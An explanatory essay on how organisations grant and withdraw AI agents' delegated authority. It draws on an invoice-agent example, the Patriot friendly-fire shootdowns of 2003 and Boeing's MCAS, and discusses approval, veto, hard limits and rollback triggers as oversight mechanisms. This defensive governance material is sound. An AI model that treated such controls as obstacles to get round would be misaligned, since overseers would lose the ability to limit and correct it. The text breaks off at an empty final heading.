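# Lessons from automation rollbacks for expanding AI agents' delegated authority

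## What does it mean to give a machine authority and take it back?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or placing orders. Whoever deploys an agent must decide which actions it may take without a person's approval. Those actions, with their limits on scale, place and conditions, are the agent's delegated authority. The decision is older than AI agents. Armies have faced it with missile batteries, airlines with autopilots, securities firms with trading programs, and governments with self-driving cars and benefit payments. Several times, people gave a machine the power to act, something went wrong, and they took some or all of that power back. A rollback is any such withdrawal or narrowing of authority, from an added approval step to a complete shutdown.

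A hypothetical small company sets up an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. In January the agent only drafts replies, and the bookkeeper reads each draft and sends it. By March she is changing almost nothing, so the company lets the agent send routine replies on its own. In June it also lets the agent pay invoices of up to £500 from suppliers the company has paid before. In September a supplier sends the same invoice twice under two different numbers, and the agent pays both. The company goes back to having the bookkeeper confirm every payment, but still lets the agent send routine replies.

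### Capability, access and authority

The agent could probably have paid an invoice in January. Its capability, meaning what a system is able to do whether or not anyone allows it, may not have changed all year. Its access may not have changed either, if the company connected it to the bank account on the first day so that it could look up old payments. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) separates both from justified authority. An agent may be able to perform an action and have legitimate access to everything the action needs, while the evidence, the current conditions or the organisation's policy still do not justify allowing it.

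Companies already require employees to ask before doing some tasks they are fully able to do, as Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a governance framework from ExxonMobil. Under their framework, reviewers rate what an agent can do on a five-level scale, and the rating sets a ceiling. Risk, reversibility and accountability then determine how far below the ceiling the agent operates. This lets the company lower the allowed level without reassessing the agent's capability. For example, it can stop the invoice agent from making payments without having to show that the agent got worse in September.

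The comparison with staff is imperfect, though. Shajari notes that professional judgement, career incentives and the prospect of punishment restrain an employee in ways that do not carry over to software. A bookkeeper may well hold back payment on an odd-looking invoice even though the rules let her pay it. With an agent, the company has to replace that restraint with explicit controls where it can, and some of it has no straightforward equivalent. The firmest kind of control is a hard limit, a bound that software enforces automatically before an action takes effect. For example, the bank's system might reject any payment from the agent above £500. Merely instructing the agent to stay under £500 does not create a hard limit, because no software enforces the instruction.

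### Approval, veto and no involvement

A company can give a machine one of three levels of authority. At the first, a person must approve each action before it happens. For AI agents, this is usually done through a permission prompt, which asks the agent's user to approve or reject one proposed action. At the second, the action goes ahead unless a person vetoes it. For example, an agent might queue each payment for an hour, then send it unless the bookkeeper cancels. At the third, no person is involved in the action, and the bookkeeper learns about the payment afterward from the bank statement.

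Approval and veto can look alike because both let a person stop an action, but they have different results when the person doesn't respond. If the bookkeeper is at lunch, payments that need her approval wait for her, while payments she can only veto go out.

Military terms for these positions come up often. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) calls control "in-the-loop" when people make all or most of the decisions, and "on-the-loop" when the system runs itself while people set goals and can intervene. He keeps "autonomy" for systems that run with no human guidance and no way for people to step in. Hawley is a US Army psychologist who spent more than 35 years around the Patriot air defence system. Patriot has one mode that needs an operator's approval to fire and another that fires unless an operator stops it.

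Finer scales exist. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, gave the field a scale of ten levels. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use five, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They take one agent, with a fixed model and a fixed set of tools, and run the same research request through the levels. At the lowest, the user does the research and the agent suggests search queries. At the middle level the agent plans and does the work while the user comments and asks for changes. Since the model and tools stay the same throughout, the example supports their main claim, that autonomy is a design decision which developers can make separately from capability. (Their "approver" is someone the agent consults only about high-consequence actions, so the label means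 less oversight than approval of every action.)

### Why authority is not a single level

Authority has several dimensions, though scales like these encourage people to picture it as a ladder and a rollback as a step down. The invoice agent's authority in June covers certain kinds of action (replying and paying) up to a certain amount. It also has a duration, which might be a three-month trial or how long the agent may run before someone looks at the results. The agent's actions differ in how easy they are to reverse. And its authority holds only under the operating conditions for which the company tested and approved it, such as known suppliers and ordinary invoices.

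These dimensions vary independently. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that has little reach, because it can use only a calculator, but a lot of autonomy, because it runs all day without supervision. They contrast it with an agent that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a government announcement from January 2026, likewise names an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data as separate powers to limit. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, also lists the scope and reversibility of the agent's actions in its summary of the framework.

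Reversibility is the dimension people most easily confuse with oversight. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as a property of the action, which depends on how the tool works and what it takes in practice to undo the action, not on who authorised it. For example, a bookkeeper's approval doesn't make a bank transfer easier to recover. Zheng and colleagues contrast an agent that commits changes to a source-control repository, which is reversible because the repository keeps every earlier version of the code, with one that sends control commands to an industrial chemical process, which is not reversible.

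Shajari puts the point about dimensions formally. Write $A \preceq B$ when authority $A$ is no more permissive than authority $B$ in any dimension. It follows that every request that $A$ allows, $B$ allows too:

$$\{q : q \models A\} \subseteq \{q : q \models B\}$$

Here $q$ is a requested action, and $q \models A$ means that the request satisfies every limit in $A$. The relation is a partial order, so for some pairs of authorities neither $A \preceq B$ nor $B \preceq A$ holds. Suppose the company responds to the double payment by restricting the agent to its three largest suppliers, but raises the limit to £2,000 because those suppliers send bigger bills. The agent can now make a £1,500 payment to one of the three, which it could not do before, but it can no longer pay £50 to anyone else. Shajari calls this kind of change, which is neither an expansion nor a contraction, a lateral reconfiguration.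 An organisation could describe such a change as tighter control because one limit is stricter, even though another is looser and exposes it to larger losses.

### Gates, triggers and the forms of a rollback

The company gave its agent more authority in March because the bookkeeper had stopped finding mistakes. That reason was not a gate, which is a requirement for evidence, stated in advance, that the agent must meet before its authority increases. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) give the example of an agent that coordinates the discharge of hospital patients. Before building it, the hospital's team commits to a threshold of cutting discharge delays by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. Arora and colleagues argue that without a threshold fixed in advance, no result could show that the decision to use an agent was wrong. Their threshold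 is for deciding whether to use an agent at all, and it measures usefulness more than safety, but the reasoning applies just as well to letting an existing agent do more.

A trigger is a stated event or measurement that reduces a machine's authority. Arora and colleagues' hospital agent must give up control if missing chart data stay unresolved for two hours, if a system becomes unavailable, or if a clinician overrides it. The invoice company had no trigger in September, so it improvised.

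A trigger for reducing an agent's authority need not involve any fault in the agent. Shajari's example is a trading agent whose owner tested it under assumptions about the market's volatility and liquidity. When a severe disruption breaks those assumptions, the results are still an accurate record of the tests, but they no longer apply to the current market. The agent's authority should shrink even though its model, strategy and credentials have not changed. Shajari built a prototype and ran it against a simulated broker. This shows that software can reduce and restore authority in this way, but it is little evidence of how well anyone would choose the conditions for doing so in a live market.

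Once something has set off a rollback, it can take several forms. For the invoice agent they would look like this:

- A halt: the agent stops altogether, for an hour or until someone has worked out what happened.
- A return to a manual mode: the bookkeeper pays the invoices herself, perhaps with the agent still sorting them.
- Lower limits: £500 becomes £100, or the agent may make only ten payments a day.
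- Restored approval: the agent prepares each payment and the bookkeeper confirms it, which is what the company chose.
- Withdrawal from some conditions: the agent keeps paying domestic suppliers and loses the foreign ones.
- Abandonment: the company drops the agent and does not bring it back.

Organisations often combine these forms or move through them in sequence. Most leave some of the machine's authority in place, and all but the last allow organisations to restore the rest. Shajari accordingly treats authority as a reversible state that should depend on current evidence, and rejects the idea that it is a rank an agent earns as it matures.

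Several of the forms also assume that a person is ready to take the work back, an assumption that has worried researchers for more than forty years.

### The work that automation leaves to people

By the summer the bookkeeper's job is mostly to watch. This is supervisory control, in which a machine acts and a person watches, ready to intervene. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes people who set the initial conditions, monitor the process and adjust it now and then, while a computer continuously senses and responds.

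The classic account of what goes wrong here is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Her argument starts with designers who see the human operator as unreliable and try to remove them. The designers automate every task they can work out how to automate, which leaves the operator they did not trust with the easy tasks to do an arbitrary collection of tasks they could not automate.

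Operators who only monitor an automated process gradually lose the ability to take over from it. Their manual skill decays without use, and so does their knowledge of the process, because people retrieve best what they use often. An expert who has spent a year monitoring may now be a novice. Operators also lose track of what the plant is doing at the moment. Bainbridge observes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to find this out, but someone answering an alarm doesn't have that time. Because the need to take over usually means that something is already wrong, the job then calls for more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

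Monitoring alone is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a written log doesn't help, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A more basic problem is that operators can't check a computer's decisions as they happen if the plant installed it because it decides faster and on more information than a person can. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training.

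Bainbridge supports her argument with scattered studies but does not measure the size of the effect. Parts of the argument apply poorly to office work, because paying invoices requires no fine motor control that could decay. The part about knowledge applies quite well. For example, a bookkeeper who has not handled an invoice since June may have forgotten which supplier tends to bill twice. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited the argument three decades later with case studies from three domains, and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

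Such arrangements can fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, even against other evidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish errors of omission, where a person does nothing because the machine raised no alert, from errors of commission, where a person follows the machine's wrong directions. The bookkeeper commits the first if she misses the double payment because the agent did not flag it. She commits the second if she confirms a payment to a fraudster because the agent marked the account as verified. The bias can survive a great deal of contrary evidence. Kahn and colleagues cite the UK Post Office, where officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of people who ran local branches were thieves than that the accounting software was faulty. The faulty system led to the wrongful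 prosecution of 736 of them.

The other term is brittleness, a system's inability to handle unusual or ambiguous situations reliably. One invoice under two numbers is a small example. Brittleness and automation bias make each other worse. A brittle system performs well as long as conditions stay ordinary. A long run of good performance leads people to stop checking, so the unusual case tends to arrive when nobody is looking closely. Hawley reports that long periods of successful operation lead to complacency among operators.

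### The selection problem

The best-known rollbacks followed highly visible disasters, such as crashes, deaths or very large losses, so they are not a random sample of automation. Nobody writes an inquiry report when a machine operates with authority for decades without incident, or when a small company quietly turns a feature off. Kahn and colleagues observe that automation has made flying safer overall, which nobody could learn from a collection of accident reports. Famous cases can show how a failure unfolded and what a particular rollback did, but not how often giving a machine authority ends badly.

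The record of causes is uneven too. Bainbridge says that designers' errors can be a major source of operating problems, but that people who had collected data on these errors were reluctant to publish it, partly because people report some kinds of error more readily than others. Inquiries also work backwards from a known outcome, which can make the warning signs look clearer than they were to the people on duty.

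Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, are mostly missing from the sample as well. Hawley describes anecdotal reports from the 1991 Gulf War that Patriot batteries in automatic mode had come close to engaging friendly aircraft. The Army still came out of the war more confident in the automatic mode. Commanders restricted the system only in 2003, after a Patriot shot down a British Tornado. The Air Force imposed a much stricter limit after a Patriot also shot down a US Navy F-18. Anyone listing automation rollbacks in 2002 would have had no reason to include Patriot, although by Hawley's account the weaknesses behind the 2003 losses were already there.

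## Why did Patriot batteries lose the authority to fire in 2003?

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptor missiles at hostile ones. In semi-automatic mode it needs an operator's approval to fire, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

### How crews came to rely on automatic mode

An engineer at the prime contractor told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, the first operational US defence against ballistic missiles, which was deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard's job was to stop the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and a country under nuclear attack will tolerate a lot of risk. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where it is much easier to mistake one kind of object for another. Its automatic mode was also nearly all-or-none,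 with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement under way.

Some people in the Army wanted automatic mode to be Patriot's normal mode. Hawley worked on studies of the system from the late 1970s until the Army fielded it in January 1984. Those studies supported the opposite view, because the logic was too brittle against aircraft. The Army's first guidance told units not to use automatic mode, but the mode stayed in the system because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. So for about seven years, Patriot had an automatic mode that the guidance did not give it the authority to use.

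That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. The Army had been upgrading Patriot since 1988 to engage short-range ballistic missiles, and Hawley argues that such engagements are too fast and too complex for a person to run step by step. Crews switched to automatic mode, which was reasonable for this kind of target. The number of Scuds Patriot destroyed is disputed, but it clearly failed in the last days of the war, when a Scud hit a US barracks at Dhahran and killed 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) recounts that Army investigators blamed a timing error in Patriot's software that grew worse the longer the computer ran.

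The Army still came home trusting the automatic mode, and it extended that trust well beyond Scuds. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's work on fitting the system to its operators, describes a culture of "trusting the system without question". A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and operator training did not cover it. Meanwhile, the Army staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and gave them less training. By Hawley's account, developers and users moved into this position gradually. As the automatic mode's role expanded, nobody ever had to show that Patriot could tell friendly aircraft from missiles well enough to fire by default.

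Hawley had warned about this in 1992. While working with the air defence school at Fort Bliss, he wrote a paper on the human side of automation that urged system and training developers to be cautious with automatic mode. He says the warning had no effect. After the 2003 shootdowns, a warrant officer from the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. The published version, *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), raises much the same problems with supervisory control as Bainbridge did. It does not oppose automation, and predicts that its use will grow because modern threats approach so fast. Since this version came out after the shootdowns, outsiders cannot easily check how specific the 1992 warning was. Hawley claims only that his field can predict what kinds of error will occur, and admits that it is poor at predicting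 when or how many.

### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

A Royal Air Force Tornado with a crew of two was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises an RAF board of inquiry's findings on what happened next.

As the Tornado began its descent, its flight profile matched the criteria in Patriot's computer for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The battery then queried the aircraft using identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a friendly aircraft automatically answers a coded radio signal, but it received no answer. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the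 cockpit might not display. The battery could not try the second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded it.

The crew's screen now showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did. The interceptor killed both airmen. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

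The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the ministry. Hawley puts it at less than ten seconds. The difference matters because a crew can make at least one check in a minute but almost none in ten seconds, and the two accounts have never been reconciled. Either way, the ministry says the crew chose to fire. A rule requiring human approval would not have saved the Tornado if the crew approved whatever the screen showed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a military news story, reports that US Central Command's own inquiry found the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent.

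### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

Commanders responded with a partial rollback. They had batteries put their launchers on standby to allow a second look before any launch, but left the batteries in automatic mode.

In automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires when the system has classified a track as a target to engage and a launcher is ready. Putting the launchers on standby prevented automatic firing because they were no longer ready. But it also meant that bringing them to ready, which had been a way to prepare, now amounted to an order to fire if a hostile track was already on the screen.

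Eleven days after the Tornado was shot down, two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to their aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's summary, in which one Patriot battery mistook an F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, detected the same track and concluded that a missile was heading for it and the troops it was defending, with each report making the others more convincing.

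The tactical director at the command centre then told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. By Hawley's account, the director only wanted to be prepared, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic. The first available launcher fired. Hawley attributes the track to radar interference rather than a ballistic missile. The interceptor searched for a missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18. The jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

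According to Central Command's summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which makes the firing sound deliberate. Hawley's version seems more likely, because he worked from the inquiry documents and his account agrees with *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004). Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had been embedded with the battalion before the shootdown. His unnamed Army sources told him that the order set off an automated launch before anyone could open the display that would have shown whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft. They also said that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, and much of the story therefore depends on memory.

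The same sources described how the other F/A-18 survived. Its label on the screen also changed from unknown track to ballistic missile, and another battery, about 100 miles to the south, received orders to launch. The officers there had more time because they were further back, and they held fire to look at the flight data.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command later told the Post that it planned no discipline. The standby arrangement deserves more of the blame than he does. It left the automatic mode in place and relied on everyone remembering, under pressure, that a familiar order now had a different effect. (Knight Capital, a trading firm, also made things worse with an attempted reversal, in 2012.)

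### What the Air Force took away

Army Patriot units operate under Air Force control. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controllers authorised each shot.

Requiring permission to fire was close to switching Patriot off as a defence against ballistic missiles, because, as Hawley points out, there is often too little time to get permission before a missile lands. On 20 March, according to Riggs, Army commanders had credited a Patriot battery with protecting 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters from an Iraqi missile. Under the new rule, a missile like that might well have landed before permission came. By luck, Patriot had no more ballistic missiles to shoot at during the invasion, so the rollback caused no visible harm.

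The Air Force could have withdrawn only the authority to fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles. That would have covered the Tornado and left missile defence unchanged, but it would not have covered the F/A-18, which appeared on the screens as a ballistic missile, the target Patriot was there to shoot. A limit on which targets a system may engage works only if the system can tell them apart, and Patriot had failed to do that. Another option was to put the batteries in semi-automatic mode, so that an order to ready the launchers could not set off an unintended shot. But this would have slowed every ballistic missile engagement, and a crew that believed the screen could still have approved the shot.

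### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft but otherwise did its job. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, called Patriot's missile defence in the war a "substantial success". Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The panel counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable one, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Patriot units did not fire at another six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land, a Central Command spokeswoman said in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

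US Patriot units made 11 engagements, two of them (18%) against friendly aircraft. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements. In the third, an F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to his aircraft. No Patriot fired in that incident, so two in 11 is the better figure for judging the authority to fire.

An 18% error rate sounds like the record of an inaccurate machine, but a very accurate one could produce it. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the war. Suppose that the system wrongly engages one friendly aircraft in every 20,000 sorties, so that 99.995% of flights pass safely. The expected number of false engagements is then

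$$\frac{41{,}000}{20{,}000} \approx 2$$

and, beside nine real missiles, the share of engagements that are false is

$$\frac{2}{9 + 2} \approx 18\%.$$

If the enemy fired 900 missiles instead of nine, with the same machine and air traffic, and the system engaged them all, there would still be about two false engagements, but they would make up only 0.2% of the total. This is the base-rate effect. When real targets are rare, even a tiny error rate among everything else can make a large share of the alarms false. The Defense Science Board likewise noted that Patriot's design, with its largely automatic operation, suited heavy missile attacks, whereas the crews in Iraq faced some 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. A good record against missiles in 1991 could not have shown how often Patriot would fire wrongly among so many friendly aircraft.

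The figure of one in 20,000 is chosen to fit the outcome, and two events are too few to estimate a rate reliably. Sorties may also be the wrong denominator, because many of the about 60 Patriot units deployed could observe the same flight. The Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. Two errors in two million observations would be a rate of one in a million.

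The system certainly displayed false targets far more often than it fired at them. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks. If there were 200, alongside nine real missiles, only about 4% of the missile tracks on crews' screens were real. Before the invasion, Riggs's team watched soldiers in a command post focus on an apparent incoming missile, which was actually a Navy F-18, until a contractor's employee burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but the Army did not tell Patriot units in Kuwait, according to an internal report that Riggs cites. Mostly, people or luck kept these errors from causing wrongful shootdowns, and a count of those would have been zero until 22 March.

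### Competing explanations

The RAF board found that a working IFF reply would have prevented the Tornado's misclassification. The Defense Science Board found that IFF's encrypted mode had performed very poorly across the war. Training exercises had shown the same weakness, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Better IFF would probably have done less to protect the F/A-18, though, if the track that triggered the launch did not match a real object.

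Isolation also explains the Tornado shootdown better than the F/A-18 one. The battery that shot down the Tornado was still waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States, and reached its headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio. In the MIT thesis *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) stresses that the crew therefore had only one way to identify the aircraft, the encrypted IFF query. When that failed, they had nothing to check it against. In the F/A-18 case, the batteries and the command centre were sharing what they saw, which made them all more certain of the same mistake.

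One possible reason is that their reports were not independent. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol suggests that two similar radars tracking one aircraft could together create a false missile track. This is a guess, but Ding gives the same explanation for the F/A-18 shootdown. If it is right, a second battery nearby may have helped cause the error, so its agreement should have been treated as weak evidence of a real missile.

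Training mattered in both cases. The Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills", and the RAF board noted that crews had not practised recognising false alarms. Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have done much, given how little time and information they had. The battery that spared the second F/A-18 is some evidence against him, since its officers used data already in the system, but they also had more time. According to Riggs, the battery that had fired on White saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen the next day and lost contact with its headquarters. Its equipment and training had not changed, but its commanders no longer trusted the display, so they held fire even though they had authority to shoot.

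Ding traces the problem further back, to how the Pentagon buys software. Contractors settled Patriot's requirements at the outset and heard from operators only near the end, when changing the basic design was too expensive. This explains well why known faults survived into the war, but it explains less well why crews were using automatic mode at all, or why commanders left it on after the Tornado was shot down. The Army could have made both decisions differently with the same software. Ding also relies heavily on Hawley's work and on interviews with Hawley, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

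The two shootdowns involved different faults, a dead transponder and a phantom track, but both led to a false classification. People had learned to believe the system's classifications, and fixing either fault would not have stopped them from believing a false one caused by another fault.

### What changed and what did not

The Air Force kept the authority to fire after the war ended. In 2017, Hawley wrote that similar restrictions were still in place and that the Air Force retained authority over any Patriot shot. Armed forces rarely publish their current rules of engagement, so any later change may not be public.

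Friendly fire has continued. In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) initially blamed Kuwaiti air defences, but later reports, described in AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, point to a fighter aircraft, so a Patriot does not appear to have been involved.

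Hawley thinks the Army's most important change was accepting that the system is not always right. The Army added oversight to the decisions that lead to a launch, put situations like those of 2003 into training, and began teaching operators to question the system's classifications. The Defense Science Board had asked for this kind of shift, with more operator control and exercises with surprises.

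*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) defines "positive human control" as a decision to shoot, or not to shoot, that comes from conscious problem solving and not from going along with the machine. Hawley says that official Army policy never defined the term clearly, and that in practice people considered the requirement met if someone was sitting at the console. He argues that with a poorly trained crew, the system is in effect fully automatic in any mode.

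According to Hawley, training changed least. Courses did not get much longer, and the Army still moved people out of crew positions before they became proficient. In 2006 it tested new software meant to correct the problems of 2003, along with a larger command post so that decisions would no longer be left to two people in a van. Mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent" during the test, Hawley wrote. His team was pressed hard to support releasing the software on the promise of later fixes. In 2017 he was still reporting similar incidents in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

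The rules for acting on test results help explain this. The programme manager had to produce a plan to fix any equipment fault that a test exposed, and the Army's independent evaluator tracked the work. If a test showed that crews could not operate the equipment safely, the evaluator could inform the commands in charge of training, but judged that it had no authority to demand a plan from them.

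## What went wrong when aircraft automation gained authority?

Patriot's automatic mode took on its larger role gradually. In contrast, an automatic function that pushed down the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX gained much of its authority in a single design change in March 2016, the year before the airliner entered service. Boeing's emails and test records show how this happened. After false sensor readings triggered the function, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on the two flights died.

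### What MCAS did

The function is the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines are larger than the previous 737's and sit higher and further forward. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, explains in *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that the engines' size and position made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow when the aircraft was close to a stall. An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, becomes too steep and the wings lose lift.

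Boeing corrected the feel of the column with software. When the angle of attack rose too high, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose tended to drop and the pilot had to pull harder to hold it up. It worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, so on most flights it would do nothing. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian inquiry into the Lion Air crash, adds that Boeing also had a commercial reason, which was to make the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots could switch without simulator training.

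### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

In the first design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. It acted only at high speed, when both the angle of attack and the g-force passed set levels. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, where the tail has less effect and must move further. In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing let MCAS work at low speeds and raised its limit there to 2.5 degrees. Both figures appear in KNKT's report and in the US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which Democratic staff wrote in 2020.

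The stabiliser could move 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction before it reached its stop. If nobody moved it back, the number of activations needed to get there fell from

$$\frac{4.2}{0.6} = 7 \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{4.2}{2.5} \approx 1.7,$$

so the second activation was enough.

MCAS could activate repeatedly because its limit applied to each activation, not to the total. Pilots relieve a heavy control column with a trim switch, which also moves the stabiliser. MCAS reset when a pilot released that switch, and acted again five seconds later if the angle reading was still high. An invoice agent with a £500 limit per payment and no daily limit would have the same weakness.

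MCAS also came to activate on less evidence. The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS read only one at a time, alternating between flights. In the first design, the g-force condition partly checked that reading. Without that condition, a false angle reading was enough to activate MCAS on both aircraft that crashed, while they were in ordinary flight soon after takeoff.

Some people at Boeing noticed the problem. In December 2015 an engineer asked colleagues whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In June 2016 someone asked a similar question, and a colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately if the sensor was faulty. That month a test pilot had trouble trimming the aircraft when MCAS activated repeatedly. An engineer replied that he didn't think this was a safety matter, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up badly out of trim, as later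 happened to both crews.

Boeing had already built a more restrained version of MCAS for the KC-46, a military refuelling tanker. That version moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power to move the nose. It used at least two sensors, and a pilot could switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

### The assumptions Boeing kept

In 2012 Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as a "major" failure, one that might add to the crew's workload or reduce their control. It reviewed the rating after the 2016 change and kept it. Its engineers reasoned that the high-speed case was the most dangerous, and the limit at high speed had hardly changed.

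KNKT's report is inconsistent about whether anyone flew the 2.5-degree case in a simulator. One passage says pilots tested it at low speed and rated it minor, while another says the simulator tests stopped at 0.6 degrees. Either way, Boeing never simulated a faulty sensor together with the other alarms it would set off. Its pilots and engineers discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one because they expected crews to trim each one out.

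The rating determined how much evidence Boeing had to produce. A "major" failure may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, and a "hazardous" one only once in 10 million. With a "major" rating, Boeing also didn't have to do the detailed analyses used to find single points of failure. KNKT estimated that the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours by the time of the Lion Air crash. Each aircraft has two sensors, so the rate was one failure in a million sensor-hours, which meets the "major" standard but misses the "hazardous" one by a factor of ten. One failure is a weak basis for a rate, though. Earlier 737s had 25 stall warnings, mostly from faulty angle sensors, in 240 million flight hours, or about one in 10 million.

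Boeing's analysis also relied on the crew. Following FAA guidance, it assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds, and it gave no probability to their failing. Suppose the sensor fails at a rate of $\lambda$ per flight hour and a crew then loses the aircraft with probability $q$. Crashes occur at the rate $\lambda q$, and regulators want failures that destroy an aircraft to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. With KNKT's figure for $\lambda$, this requires

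$$q \le \frac{10^{-9}}{10^{-6}} = \frac{1}{1000}.$$

With the lower rate from earlier 737s, $q$ could be as high as one in a hundred. Three MAX crews are known to have faced a false MCAS activation, and two of them crashed.

Boeing had a warning that $q$ was not close to zero. In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and called the result "catastrophic". According to the House Transportation Committee, Boeing recorded this finding in successive versions of an internal document but never told the FAA, because no rule required it to.

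The Lion Air captain reacted quickly, pulling back on the column within two seconds of the first MCAS activation. On earlier 737s, pulling back interrupts any electric nose-down movement of the stabiliser. Boeing had disabled that feature while MCAS was operating, because a pilot pulling up towards a stall would otherwise have cancelled MCAS when it was meant to work. The captain's natural reaction therefore did not stop the stabiliser, and he took ten seconds to use the trim switch.

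### What pilots and regulators knew

Boeing wanted to keep the extra training for 737 pilots below the level that requires a simulator. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, staff warned that presenting MCAS as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing trim system. On 30 March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The House committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it.

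Boeing denies hiding MCAS, and it did tell some FAA staff, including flight-test staff, about the wider operating range. But it did not update the stabiliser safety assessment, and KNKT thinks the FAA's flight-control specialists may have missed the change as a result. The FAA was also handing more of its own work to Boeing, letting the company approve 28 of 87 certification plans in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

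### The warning flight and the first response

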